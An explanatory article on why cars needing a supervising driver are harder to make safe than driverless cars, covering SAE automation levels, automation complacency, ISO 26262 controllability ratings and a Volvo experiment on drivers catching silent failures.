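# Why cars that need a supervising driver are harder to make safe than driverless cars

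## The argument and the levels of automation

Partial driving automation is a feature of ordinary cars that steers, accelerates and brakes while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and corrects the car's mistakes. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and Ford's hands-free highway system are examples. A driverless car, such as a Waymo taxi with nobody at the wheel, does all the driving within a permitted area, and its passengers have nothing to do. According to an argument from human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, a car that needs a supervising driver is harder to make safe than a driverless car, even though having a person back up the software looks more cautious. The reasons given are that people supervise reliable machines badly and that software goes wrong in more ways than a driver can anticipate.

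People first made this argument about control rooms and cockpits, before automated cars existed. How strongly it applies to a car depends on which part of the driving the human keeps, and the car industry defines this fairly precisely.

### Who does what at Levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE International, an association of engineers that writes technical standards for vehicles, defines six levels of automation in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). They range from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation on any road that a human could manage). The levels differ in how much of the "dynamic driving task" the car performs, and in who must deal with the situation when the car cannot carry on. The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, controlling speed, looking out for objects and events, and responding to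 them. It does not include choosing the destination.

| | Partial automation (Level 2) | Conditional automation (Level 3) | Driverless car (Level 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | Car | Car | Car |
| Watching the road and responding to events | Driver | Car | Car |
| Coping with a failure, or with conditions the feature cannot handle | Driver, immediately | Driver, after a takeover request | Car, by a minimal risk manoeuvre |
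| Warning that the definition guarantees | None | A takeover request, then at least several more seconds of automated driving | None necessary |

In a takeover, the driver resumes control of steering or speed, and a takeover request is the signal to do so. In a minimal risk manoeuvre, the car itself ends a trip that it cannot safely continue, for instance by stopping on the shoulder. Levels 2, 3 and 4 apply only within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the maker designed the feature. Level 5 has no such limits.

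The last row of the table matters most for the argument. SAE International requires a Level 2 system to carry out the steering and speed control and to switch off at once when the driver wants it to, but not to detect its own errors. A Level 3 system must work out whether it has failed or is about to leave its operational design domain, and must then issue a timely request for the driver to take over. The standard compares the Level 3 driver to somebody who becomes aware of a fire alarm without having monitored it. This driver only has to be receptive to the request, whereas a driver using a Level 2 feature has to monitor the feature. Even with adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature that manages only speed and following distance, SAE International expects the driver "not to wait for an alert". Its public chart (SAE International, 2022) states the rule for these lower levels more bluntly: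 "You must constantly supervise these support features".

The standard's definition of a system failure excludes momentary lapses caused by the built-in limits of a Level 1 or Level 2 feature. A Level 2 car that drives through a junction because its cameras missed the stop sign may therefore not have had a system failure under this definition, although in ordinary language it has made an error. The dispute centres on silent failures like this one, which the automation neither detects nor announces and the driver must notice unaided.

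The levels describe the roles of the driver and the software, not how well either performs them. A driver who has stopped watching the road still has the role of driver. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that a car that crosses a continent without any human intervention is still a Level 2 car if its maker intends a human to supervise it. The levels are also not a safety standard. Koopman (2021) writes in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* that a car that does only the minimum for Level 2 or Level 3 is unlikely to be acceptably safe. The Level 2 definition lets the maker decide whether to check that the driver is paying attention. At Level 3, the promised warning has gaps, since the car need not announce a mechanical failure that counts as "evident", such as a burst tyre. If a maker closed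 every such gap, so that the car always reached a safe stop whatever the driver did, the car would by definition be Level 4.

### The argument in steps

With these roles in place, the case against the supervised car runs as follows.

1. Driving software makes errors, and in a Level 2 car some of them are silent failures.
2. After a silent failure the driver must notice that something is wrong, understand what the situation calls for, and act in time to prevent a crash.
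3. A driver who has seen the software work correctly for a long time watches it less closely. This decline in vigilance is automation complacency.
4. Better software produces longer stretches of correct operation, and so more complacency. The human backup weakens as the software improves.
5. An improvement in the software therefore brings a smaller improvement in the safety of the car, and over some range it may make the car more dangerous.
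6. A driverless car has no human backup to weaken. When its errors become rarer, its risk falls with them.

Steps 1 and 2 follow more or less from the definition of Level 2. Step 3 is a claim about human psychology, and most of the evidence for and against the argument concerns this step. Whether the "may" in step 5 is justified depends on how much vigilance falls, which has to be measured.

Koopman uses a hypothetical example to show how step 3 leads to step 5. Suppose a maker advertises a feature that stops at stop signs. If it stops at only half of them, the driver will not trust it, will keep a foot ready at every sign, and may well turn the feature off. If it stops at 999 signs in a row and then drives at full speed towards the thousandth, it is hard to believe that any driver will be ready to brake, because the driver will have stopped thinking about stop signs long before. The second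 car therefore runs the sign, even though its software is far better than the first car's.

Koopman adds that drivers learn the automation's strengths and weaknesses one at a time, rather than becoming complacent about it as a whole. A driver whose car handles red lights perfectly but struggles where an exit ramp splits off will relax at the lights and stay alert at the ramps. He therefore thinks a car that stops at most traffic lights is arguably more dangerous than one that stops at none, because a driver whose car never stops for lights knows to do it themselves.

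### Where the idea comes from

The psychological premise dates from about 1950, when researchers studying vigilance in the laboratory measured how long people can keep watch for rare events. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew on one of these studies (Mackworth, 1950) when she wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens.

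Bainbridge wrote about chemical plants, power stations and other industrial processes, with a few examples from aircraft. She began with designers, who regard the human operator as unreliable and try to eliminate him. But they leave him the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are likely to be the difficult ones. The operator must then watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong, and Bainbridge gave several reasons to expect him to do this badly.

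The half-hour limit was one of them. Another was that manual skill decays without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent his time watching may be inexperienced when he takes the controls. He takes them when something is already wrong and the task demands more skill than usual. He also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants sometimes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act suddenly has had no such preparation. There was also a logical difficulty in addition to these psychological ones. If engineers installed a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person can, no person can check in real time that it is making them correctly.

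Some of her remarks on remedies also apply to cars. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" rather than silently. She rejected keeping operators awake by making the computer fail more often, because they would then stop trusting it. Training could teach operators general strategies, but it could not prepare them for a specific fault that nobody had foreseen. Her last irony was that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training the humans. She held that failures that unfold within a few seconds, as many dangerous situations on the road do, need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the process.

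Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, reached a different diagnosis. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989), a report he prepared for publication by the Royal Society in 1990, he blamed poor feedback rather than automation itself. His main example was a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in one engine in 1985. The autopilot kept correcting for the resulting pull to the right until it reached the limit of what it could do. By then the crew had no time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it. Norman asked his readers to imagine that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have remarked that he kept having to correct more and more, and the crew would have started looking for the reason.

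Norman also described a United Airlines simulator study to show that the same problem can arise without automation, when a person fails silently. Captains feigned a subtle incapacity during the approach to landing. The other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and in a quarter of the cases the simulated aircraft hit the ground. Norman concluded that the automation of his day had an intermediate level of intelligence, enough to take over the work but not enough to handle every abnormality or keep people informed. He argued that designers should make it either less intelligent or more so.

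That conclusion leaves two alternatives to the middle levels of automation, and only one of them leads to driverless cars. Norman (2014) kept both open in *The Human Side of Automation*, a keynote talk to specialists in automated vehicles. He called full automation the cure for road accidents, but for the years before it arrives he recommended collaboration instead of supervision. The driver should keep making the high-level decisions about where to turn and how fast to go, while the car supplies the precise control. In the same talk he said his earlier paper had argued that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors become complacent. This shifts the emphasis somewhat, since the paper had stressed missing feedback. A designer can in principle supply feedback, whereas complacency develops because the automation works well.

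Casner, Hutchins and Norman (2016), in *The challenges of partially automated driving*, then applied the argument to cars already on the market. In an essay of the same title that introduces the article, Norman (2016) traces the argument from Bainbridge through his own paper and remarks that nothing has changed. Cars add a shortage of time. Airline pilots may take minutes to understand a problem, but they are thoroughly trained and, at cruising height, miles above the ground. A driver has had little training and may have only a fraction of a second to respond. At 60 miles an hour a car covers roughly 90 feet every second, so a delay that would be trivial in a cockpit uses up the available road. How long drivers actually take has to be measured by experiment. Norman argues that partial automation gives these drivers a false sense of security and needs their help so seldom that they are not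 ready to give it.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes this tradition. It starts from Bainbridge's article and objects to treating human variability as a liability to eliminate or control. It argues that variability is an indispensable asset and that few of the usual human-factors remedies would work without it. The objection has some weight against any account that treats the driver only as a defective component, since drivers do rescue supervised cars from situations that the software cannot handle. It has less weight against step 3, because even a resourceful driver has no chance to help while not looking at the road.

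### A simple model of error and oversight

A little arithmetic makes the argument more exact. Let *e* be the number of errors per mile that would lead to a crash if nobody corrected them, and let *m* be the probability that the driver misses such an error, or corrects it too late. Then

crash risk per mile = *e* × *m*.

In an invented example, an early version of a car's software makes one dangerous error every 100 miles. Its driver is nervous and misses only 0.1% of them, which leaves one unhandled error every 100,000 miles. The maker then improves the software a hundredfold, to one error every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses 20% of them. That leaves one unhandled error every 50,000 miles. The car with the better software is twice as dangerous because the errors became 100 times rarer while the driver became 200 times more likely to miss each one.

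Better software makes a supervised car safer only if the error rate falls by a larger factor than the miss rate rises. The argument therefore depends on how fast drivers become less attentive, since hardly anyone would deny that they do. Compared with the early version in the example, a car that makes one error per 1,000 miles is less safe only if its driver misses more than 1% of errors. That threshold rises to 10% at one error per 10,000 miles and 50% at one per 50,000 miles.

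The argument no longer applies once the software errs less than once per 100,000 miles, because the car is then safer than the early version even if the driver misses every error. Step 5 can therefore be true only in a middle range, where the software is good enough that the driver stops paying attention but not good enough to do without a driver. The width of this range depends on what share of errors the nervous driver of the early version missed. If that share had been only 0.01%, the early version would have had one unhandled error per million miles, and the software would have had to err less often than that before it was certain to be safer.

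The model is crude in at least two respects. It counts the driver only as someone who catches errors, but a startled driver may also grab the wheel when nothing is wrong and cause a crash that the software would have avoided. It also treats *m* as a single number. If Koopman is right that drivers learn the car's weaknesses one at a time, then each kind of error has its own error rate and its own miss rate, and the total risk is the sum of their products. Suppose, to take another invented example, that a car is prone to twenty kinds of error, each of which occurs once per 100,000 miles. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year will face about two errors a year but will meet any particular kind only once in ten years, and so will get almost no practice at catching it. The variety of software errors, which is the second ground of the argument, therefore adds to the first.

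### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that supervised cars are harder to make safe can be confused with similar claims that are false or need heavy qualification. In particular, supervised cars are not harder to build than driverless cars. A Level 4 car must do everything that a Level 2 car does, and must also recognise its own failures and bring itself to a safe stop. Norman observed in 2014 that software could already cope with a very high percentage of driving situations, and that the last few per cent contained the most daunting challenges. A maker of supervised cars can leave those situations to the driver, which is why such cars reached the market first and in large numbers.

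The claim that a supervised car is more dangerous than a driverless one with equally good software is also false in the model, because removing the driver raises the miss rate to 100%. In the invented example, the relaxed driver still catches four errors out of five, so the car has an unhandled error every 50,000 miles. Without him it would have one every 10,000 miles. The claim could be true only if drivers caused more crashes by mistaken takeovers than they prevented. But makers do not face a choice between cars with equally good software, because a company can sell a supervised car with an error rate that would be unacceptable in a driverless one. They usually choose between weaker software with a supervisor and stronger software without one.

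The argument also does not imply that partial automation is worse than ordinary driving, since human drivers make plenty of errors too. Norman, who did much to spread the warning, expected automation to reduce the number of accidents and injuries even during the dangerous transition, though he thought the remaining accidents would tend to be big.

The remaining claim is that a supervised car is harder to show safe, and therefore harder to bring reliably to a given level of safety. The maker of a driverless car has to establish one main quantity, the rate of dangerous errors within the operational design domain. Even this is difficult, because the United States had roughly one death for every 100 million miles of driving, by Norman's figures for 2014, and a fleet must cover enormous distances to show that it does better. The maker of a supervised car also has to establish the miss rate, which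 depends on customers who differ from one another and from professional test drivers, and who change as they get used to the car. Halving the error rate of a driverless car halves the risk from those errors. In a supervised car, any improvement to the software may also change the miss rate, so the maker has to measure that rate again to know how much the risk has changed.

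## Mechanical faults and software errors: what safety standards expect of the driver

Car makers were estimating how well drivers cope with a failing car long before they sold cars that steer themselves. They use controllability, the likelihood that a driver can prevent harm once a fault has occurred. If crash risk is the error rate times the miss rate *m*, controllability is roughly one minus *m*. For example, when 99% of drivers can cope with a fault, *m* for that fault is about 1%. The international standard ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, sets out the rules for using controllability. It covers safety-related systems with electrical or electronic parts in production cars, including their software.

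Monkhouse's doctoral thesis, *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes* (2022), traces the automotive use of controllability to DRIVE, a group of European research projects of the early 1990s. The DRIVE engineers sorted hazardous events into five levels, from nuisances that would never turn into an accident to events whose outcome no human action could improve. A later project compared such desk assessments with vehicle simulations, and the two agreed reasonably well for the hazards it simulated. Controllability therefore had some empirical support, though for cars in which a person was always driving.

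### How ISO 26262 rates a hazard

Engineers start by assuming that a fault has happened. They list the driving situations in which it could matter and rate each one for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity is how bad the injuries would be in the resulting crash, from S1 (light or moderate) to S3 (life-threatening, with survival uncertain, or fatal). Exposure is how likely the car is to be in that situation, from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high). It does not depend on how likely the fault is. Exposure to fast driving is high because cars often travel at speed, even if the steering rarely fails. Controllability has the following classes.

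| Class | Description in ISO 26262 | Share of drivers or other road users who can usually avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No percentage |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

The three judgements together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, or a lower grade, QM, for hazards that ordinary quality management can deal with. The standard sets out the combinations in a table, which is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. A hazard with the highest severity and exposure (S3 and E4) is therefore a D if engineers judge it to be C3, a C if they judge it to be C2, and a B if they judge it to be C1.

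The ASIL letter determines how much work goes into the design. According to EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work*, the statistical calculation of hardware failure applies only from ASIL B upwards, and C and D have more complex verification requirements. The same article says the standard highly recommends software analysis for D but leaves it optional for lower levels. A favourable controllability class therefore lets a maker build a part less rigorously, because the driver is expected to deal with the consequences.

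*Agonising Over ASILS*, a paper from the motor maker Protean Electric, identifies controllability as the critical factor in the rating but finds it unclear how engineers should build the evidence for the class they choose. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* notes that engineers must make many assumptions even with the standard's own examples. Monkhouse reports that the controllability class often rests on the judgement of experts who know the feature and have experience of how cars handle. She considers this workable for an industry that has changed its products slowly and kept nearly the same controls for a century.

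Engineers can also use the method to set limits they can test. Her example is a fault in an electronic engine controller that makes the car accelerate too hard. Based on how drivers are likely to respond, the designers can require that acceleration never exceed what the driver asked for by more than 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than one second. The controller limits the engine if it detects a larger excess. Up to that limit, the driver only has to brake or ease off the accelerator, which most people do without thinking.

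### Two faults side by side

Suppose one car's brake booster, which multiplies the force of the driver's foot on the pedal, gradually loses power. In another car, the steering motor suddenly receives a wrong command on a motorway. Either fault could kill, and both arise in common driving situations, so their severity and exposure are the same. An illustrative rating looks like this.

| | Gradual loss of brake assistance | Sudden wrong steering command at motorway speed |
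|---|---|---|
| Severity | S3 | S3 |
| Exposure | E4 | E4 |
| What the driver notices | A pedal that grows heavier from one stop to the next | A swerve that has already begun |
| Correct response | Press harder, then get the car repaired | Turn the wheel back by the right amount |
| Time to respond | Many stops | About a second |
| Controllability | C1 | C3 |
| Rating | ASIL B | ASIL D |

The figure of about a second comes from the width of the lane. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. If the wrong command accelerates it sideways at 2 metres per second squared, it reaches the line in just under one second.

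Published ratings mostly support the contrast. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018) applies the procedure for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. It gives a B to the loss of power steering assistance, even when the loss is sudden and unannounced, because the driver can still turn the wheels by muscle. A car that steers itself in an unwanted direction gets a D. The evidence on brakes is less clear, because the report does not rate a gradual loss of assistance separately. It gives insufficient braking as a whole a D, since a hazard takes the rating of its worst scenario and the report considers 201 scenarios for the braking system. The B in the table is therefore justified only if the assistance fades gradually and the engineers have dealt separately with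 the possibility of sudden loss.

### What an attentive driver is worth

Brewer and colleagues also rated a lane-centring system, the part of partial automation that keeps a car in its lane. Its controllability class for Level 2 depended on whether the driver was paying attention, so they rated the system twice.

| Hazard | Level 2, driver engaged | Level 2, driver not engaged |
|---|---|---|
| The system steers too little and the car leaves its lane | B | D |
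| The system switches off unexpectedly | B | D |
| Control passes badly between driver and system | B | D |
| The system obstructs other vehicle systems | B | D |
| The system actively steers the car out of its lane | D | D |

For four of the five hazards, an attentive driver lowers the rating by two letters, from D to B. The fifth is rated D either way, so for that hazard a designer cannot count on even an alert driver. At Levels 3 to 5, all five hazards are rated D. Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on controllability for Levels 4 and 5, and chose the most cautious class because the car may have no steering wheel. The maker of a driverless car therefore has to meet the stricter requirements from the start, which is one reason such a car is harder to build. The maker of a Level 2 car can claim the B rating for four of the hazards, but that rating is justified only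 while drivers watch the road.

A maker can leave out some backup hardware when the driver is expected to take over after a fault. For example, a lane-centring system with an engaged driver may switch off when its two controllers disagree, because the driver is ready to steer. A system that has to keep working after a fault needs backup hardware, such as a third controller, so that the two that agree can overrule the other. It also needs steering or brakes that keep responding.

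Brewer and colleagues treated inattention by a Level 2 driver as "foreseeable misuse", the standard's term for improper use that a maker should expect. They concluded that it may be prudent to assume the driver is not engaged unless the car can reliably check.

Monkhouse traces the difficulty to assumptions that engineers seldom had to state. They assumed that the driver is always fully in control and therefore always knows what is happening around the car, and that a system can safely shut down when it detects its own failure. Her example of how this goes wrong is lane-keeping assistance, which nudges a drifting car back into its lane. A driver who needs that help has probably already lost track of the road, and so is unlikely to notice if the system fails, even though they must then cope without it.

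ISO 26262 has a further weakness when applied to supervised automation. It assigns a controllability class to a hazard in a given situation, and that class stays the same however rarely the fault occurs. This is reasonable when a person is driving, because they are already watching the road with both hands on the wheel. If the argument about complacency is right, however, supervising drivers miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. An engineer who reduces the fault rate without revising the controllability class may therefore overestimate the driver's ability to respond when a fault does occur.

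### Faults, and systems that work as built

Safety engineers distinguish random hardware failures from systematic faults in electronic systems. In a random hardware failure, a component such as a sensor or a power supply breaks unpredictably. Engineers can estimate how often this happens across many components, and can fit duplicates. A systematic fault is a mistake in the design or the code. Every copy of the product contains it, and it takes effect whenever the right conditions arise, so a second identical computer gives no protection. Monkhouse explains that systematic faults are difficult to quantify, which is why the standards prescribe development methods for them as well as reliability targets.

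A driving system may also cause harm when nothing in it has failed. ISO 26262 expressly excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they perform when working as designed. Engineers disagreed about what the standard's term "malfunctioning behaviour" covered, and the disagreement became serious once cars relied on cameras and complex algorithms to perceive their surroundings. In 2019, ISO therefore published a specification on the safety of the intended functionality, which later became a full standard, ISO 21448.

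ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when a system works as built but its design or perception is inadequate for the situation. Such an inadequacy is called a functional insufficiency, and it does harm when it meets a triggering condition. Suppose a recognition program has not been trained to recognise an overturned lorry. The car could still drive at the lorry even if the program's code had no errors and its computer was working properly. Developing the same program to ASIL D would not help, because the extra rigour reduces mistakes in carrying out the design, and here the design itself does not cover the case.

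ISO 21448 suggests looking for triggering conditions in field data, prior knowledge and lessons from earlier projects. Engineers then rate the resulting hazards by severity, exposure and controllability, much as before. Monkhouse sees this as an improvement, but she says analysts must still imagine what might go wrong, and the number of combinations to consider grows explosively once they include the outside world. A car that handles junctions, pedestrians and traffic lights can go wrong in far more ways than one that only keeps its lane. Even for lane keeping, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) derived 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*.

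### Driving software, stage by stage

Driving software has to sense the surroundings, recognise the objects in them, predict how those objects will move, plan a path, and control the steering and brakes to follow it. Another part of the software tracks whether the automation is on and tells the driver. Some makers train one neural network to do several of these jobs. The same kinds of error can still occur, but it is harder to tell where they began.

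How long a driver has to act depends mainly on when the error becomes visible. Omissions are particularly awkward. A car that has failed to detect an obstacle drives exactly like a car that has detected it and does not yet need to brake. The driver can tell the two apart only after the point where gentle braking should have started. If the car travels at speed *v*, normally brakes at a rate *a*, and can brake at most at a rate *b*, then the time from that point until even an emergency stop comes too late is

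time left = (*v* / 2) × (1/*a* − 1/*b*).

If gentle braking is 3 metres per second squared and hard braking is 7, the driver has about 3 seconds at 70 miles an hour, and 1.3 seconds at 30, to notice that the car isn't braking, decide that this is an error and reach the pedal. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds would stop before the obstacle when travelling at 70 miles an hour, but when travelling at 30 would hit it at roughly 15 miles an hour. A driver who brakes without waiting to see what the car will do has more time, but will often intervene when the car was about to brake anyway.

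The times in the following table are rough estimates of this kind, worked out from ordinary speeds and distances.

| Stage | Typical error | What the driver can notice | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Fog or low sun blinds a camera, or the lane markings are too worn for it | The fog or the worn paint, but not how much the camera has lost | Many seconds if conditions worsen slowly; about 1 second if the car loses the lane in a bend |
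| Object recognition | The software takes an overturned lorry for part of the background | The lorry, and then the absence of braking | About 3 seconds at 70 mph, 1.3 seconds at 30 mph |
| Prediction | The software expects a parked car to stay where it is, and it pulls out | The parked car's movement, but not what the software expected | 1.5 seconds at 30 mph if the car is 20 metres ahead |
| Planning | The car begins a turn through too small a gap in oncoming traffic | The start of the turn, which looks like the start of a safe one | 1 to 3 seconds |
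| Control | The car steers or brakes much harder than the plan requires | A swerve or jolt, at once | About 1 second or less |
| Mode and interface logic | Lane centring switches off while the driver believes that it is on | A changed icon, perhaps a chime, perhaps nothing | About 1 second in a bend, several seconds on a straight road |

Only a control error produces an immediate physical symptom, and it leaves the driver very little time to react. Most of the other errors leave more time, but for part of that time the car appears to be driving normally.

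Predicting what people will do is especially difficult for an automated car. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf note in *Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance published by the University of York, that humans are good at anticipating one another's intentions from subtle patterns of behaviour, while an automated car struggles to judge from a pedestrian's body language whether he will step out. An attentive supervisor is better at this than the software, but cannot see the software's forecast and so does not know whether the car has allowed for the pedestrian.

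Errors in the mode logic can mislead even a driver who is watching the road. Bloomfield and colleagues mention truck drivers who used Level 2 features as if they were Level 3 and let their attention lapse. Brewer and colleagues note that it is hard to work out what several lit icons mean while steering in motorway traffic, and harder to notice that an unlit icon is significant.

### The comparison with mechanical faults

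People who drive ordinary cars also act as a backup for machinery, and they seem to manage. A slow puncture makes the car pull to one side. Overheated brakes need more and more pressure. The driver feels the change through the wheel or the pedal, and the response is the same for nearly every such fault: slow down and stop somewhere safe. (A puncture is outside the scope of ISO 26262, which deals with systems that have electrical or electronic parts, but it shows the kind of failure that drivers know.)

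Brewer and colleagues found that brake or steering problems figured in 0.76% of crashes reported to American police in 2012, and in 0.39% of fatal crashes. These small shares could mean that drivers cope well with such faults, or that the faults are rare.

Besides showing symptoms later, software errors differ from typical mechanical faults in how many cars they affect. One car's brake hose may wear out years before another's, but a software error is present in every car that runs the same version and recurs wherever the triggering condition does. The maker can correct the whole fleet with a single update, but an update can also change behaviour that drivers have got used to. A driver who has learned over a year that the car hesitates at a certain kind of junction may find that it no longer does, and that it now has trouble somewhere else. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a similar risk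 when a driver borrows or rents a car with fewer automated features and falls back on habits learned in their own. After an update, the driver faces the same difficulty in a car that looks unchanged.

The contrast between mechanical faults and software errors has exceptions. A tyre can burst at motorway speed, and a tie rod, which links the steering to a front wheel, can snap without warning. Mechanical defects may also affect a whole model. Brewer and colleagues reviewed 146 American recall campaigns involving brakes, steering and lane-keeping systems. Failed mechanical parts, such as tie rods and steering columns, accounted for the largest group of electric power steering recalls. Software errors in the stability control module were the second most common cause of brake recalls, so faults in systems thought of as mechanical can also come from software.

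Some software errors are easy to anticipate. The lane-control systems in several luxury cars that the magazine *Car and Driver* tested in 2016 disengaged on average at least once per mile over a 50-mile course. Anyone who used such a system for long would learn to expect it to disengage. In 2018, Brewer and colleagues saw no definitive evidence that lane centring had significantly increased crashes through complacency, and suggested that drivers did not trust the systems enough to become complacent. They expected complacency to become a problem later, when the systems would rarely need a person's help.

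### Limitations and misbehaviours

Whether a failure is mechanical or in software therefore matters less than whether the driver can see it coming and already knows what to do. Koopman separates limitations from misbehaviours on roughly this basis. A limitation is a predictable and evident boundary of what the system can do, which the driver understands and can comfortably handle. The car that never stops for traffic lights has such a limitation. Misbehaviours are actions that a maker cannot reasonably expect an ordinary driver to correct, such as a sudden swerve, violent acceleration, or braking that comes on too fast for anyone to compensate. Koopman calls these dangerous design defects and rejects blaming the driver for them.

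The two categories roughly match the ends of the controllability scale. An evident limitation is close to C1, and a misbehaviour is C3. Koopman's view of the sudden swerve also agrees with the D rating that Brewer and colleagues gave a car that steers itself out of its lane, whether or not the driver is attentive.

Many errors fit neither description, because the maker has stated a limitation that the driver cannot use. A system might recognise vertical traffic lights but not horizontal ones, and few drivers would realise that the difference matters. A driver who reads in the manual that the car "might not detect all traffic lights" still does not know what to look for. Other limits are a matter of degree. If a feature requires visible lane markings and does not work in fog, the driver has to judge whether the paint is too worn, or when haze has become fog, without knowing the software's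 threshold. Koopman argues that the car should enforce such limits itself, by detecting the fog, warning the driver and beginning an orderly disengagement.

This is a sensible remedy where the car can measure the condition. It does less for functional insufficiencies that the maker has not discovered, because software that misses a lorry without detecting the error cannot warn the driver of a limitation. Defining a misbehaviour by what an ordinary driver can correct is also somewhat circular, because somebody still has to find out what ordinary drivers can correct, and *Agonising Over ASILS* found that evidence hard to produce.

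### The sum over many kinds of error

For a car prone to *n* kinds of error, the simple model becomes a sum:

crash risk per mile = *e*₁*m*₁ + *e*₂*m*₂ + … + *e*ₙ*m*ₙ.

Suppose a car is prone to 100 kinds of error, each occurring once per million miles. Together they occur once per 10,000 miles, so a driver who covers 12,000 miles a year meets some error about 1.2 times a year, but any particular kind only once in 83 years. Over 50 years of driving, the driver has about a 45% chance of meeting a given kind at least once, and about a 12% chance of meeting it at least twice and so being able to apply what the first encounter taught.

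Another car might have the same total error rate but only one kind of error, such as lane centring that stops working where a slip road leaves the motorway. Its driver encounters that error 1.2 times a year and will probably know it well after a few years. If this driver misses 1% of errors and the first car's driver misses 20%, the crash risk is one per million miles for this car and one per 50,000 miles for the first. The miss rates are invented, but they show how cars with equally frequent errors could differ twentyfold in safety.

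One objection is that the driver need not recognise the kind of error to respond to it. A missed stop sign, a missed red light and a missed lorry are different errors for the programmer, but the driver should brake for all three. Someone who watches the road as if driving the car would catch many of the 100 kinds without having met any of them before. In that case variety matters much less than it does in the model. It matters most for drivers who have already relaxed and would need a cue to know where to look, and for errors that leave it unclear whether to brake, steer or do nothing.

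A fleet of 100,000 such cars covers 1.2 billion miles a year and meets each kind of error about 1,200 times, so the maker regularly learns of errors that any one driver would rarely see, provided that somebody reports them. This helps less than one might hope, because the errors that people catch get reported and corrected, and those that remain tend to be the ones that people find hardest to detect and deal with. Bloomfield and colleagues make this point about safety drivers, the people who supervise test cars, but the reasoning applies to any maker that learns of errors mainly from human interventions.

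For example, suppose drivers miss 2% of the errors of 50 kinds and 20% of the errors of the other 50, which gives a crash risk of one per 91,000 miles. If the maker eliminates the 50 kinds that drivers catch easily, errors become half as frequent, but the crash risk falls by only 9%, to one per 100,000 miles. The average miss rate rises from 11% to 20%, even though drivers are no less attentive. Eliminating the easily caught errors can therefore slow the progress of a supervised car, but it can increase the crash risk only if drivers also start to miss more of the remaining errors.

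## Experiments on drivers who must catch the car's mistakes

The earlier examples used an invented miss rate *m*. Researchers can measure the actual rate, at least for one kind of error at a time. They let people supervise a car that works well, then make it fail without warning and record who acts in time.

Trent Victor and colleagues published an experiment of this kind in *Human Factors* in 2018. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used recordings of 76 drivers from that experiment to time what each driver did in the last seconds. Victor and one of his co-authors worked at Volvo's safety centre, so this evidence against relying on drivers comes partly from a car maker.

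### One obstacle after thirty minutes

The drivers sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a test track near Gothenburg that imitates a rural road. The researchers used a "Wizard of Oz" arrangement, in which a person simulates the machine, with a safety driver in the back seat. For 30 minutes the car steered itself and followed a robot-controlled car at a constant distance, at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). There was no other traffic.

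The researchers told the drivers what the car could not do, using written instructions for 16 of them and classroom training for the other 60. The drivers learned that they had to supervise the car continuously, that they could steer or brake at any time, and that they would have to deal with some things themselves, such as potholes and objects in the lane. A test leader in the back seat watched the driver's eyes on video and triggered a reminder after long or repeated glances away from the road. If the driver ignored it, a more insistent one followed. Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and got a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds.

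The drivers then met an obstacle in their lane, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car. It first came into view over a crest, 206 metres and about 11 seconds ahead. The lead car soon hid it again, then swerved out of the lane when the Volvo was about 60 metres, or three seconds, from the obstacle. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning, so from the driver's seat the failure was silent. Pipkorn and colleagues still call it a declared limitation rather than a silent failure, because the drivers knew in principle that the car might not react to such objects.

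Three seconds was a short time, but enough to avoid the obstacle. A car travelling at 70 km/h needs about 27 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, so drivers had roughly 1.7 seconds to start braking, and somewhat longer to start steering around the obstacle. Fifty-five drivers avoided it and 21 (28%) hit it. With only 76 people, the true collision rate for this situation could plausibly be between 19% and 39%.

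### Looking at the obstacle and waiting for the car

In the last two seconds, all but one of the 76 drivers had their eyes on the road. Yet of the 21 who crashed, seven never put a hand on the wheel, ten never began to steer, and none braked.

Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers crashed because they expected the automation to act. Although the researchers had told them otherwise, 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected this, and 77% said they had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to act. The drivers also rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. Of the 46 with high trust, 21 crashed. None of the 26 with low trust or the four in between crashed.

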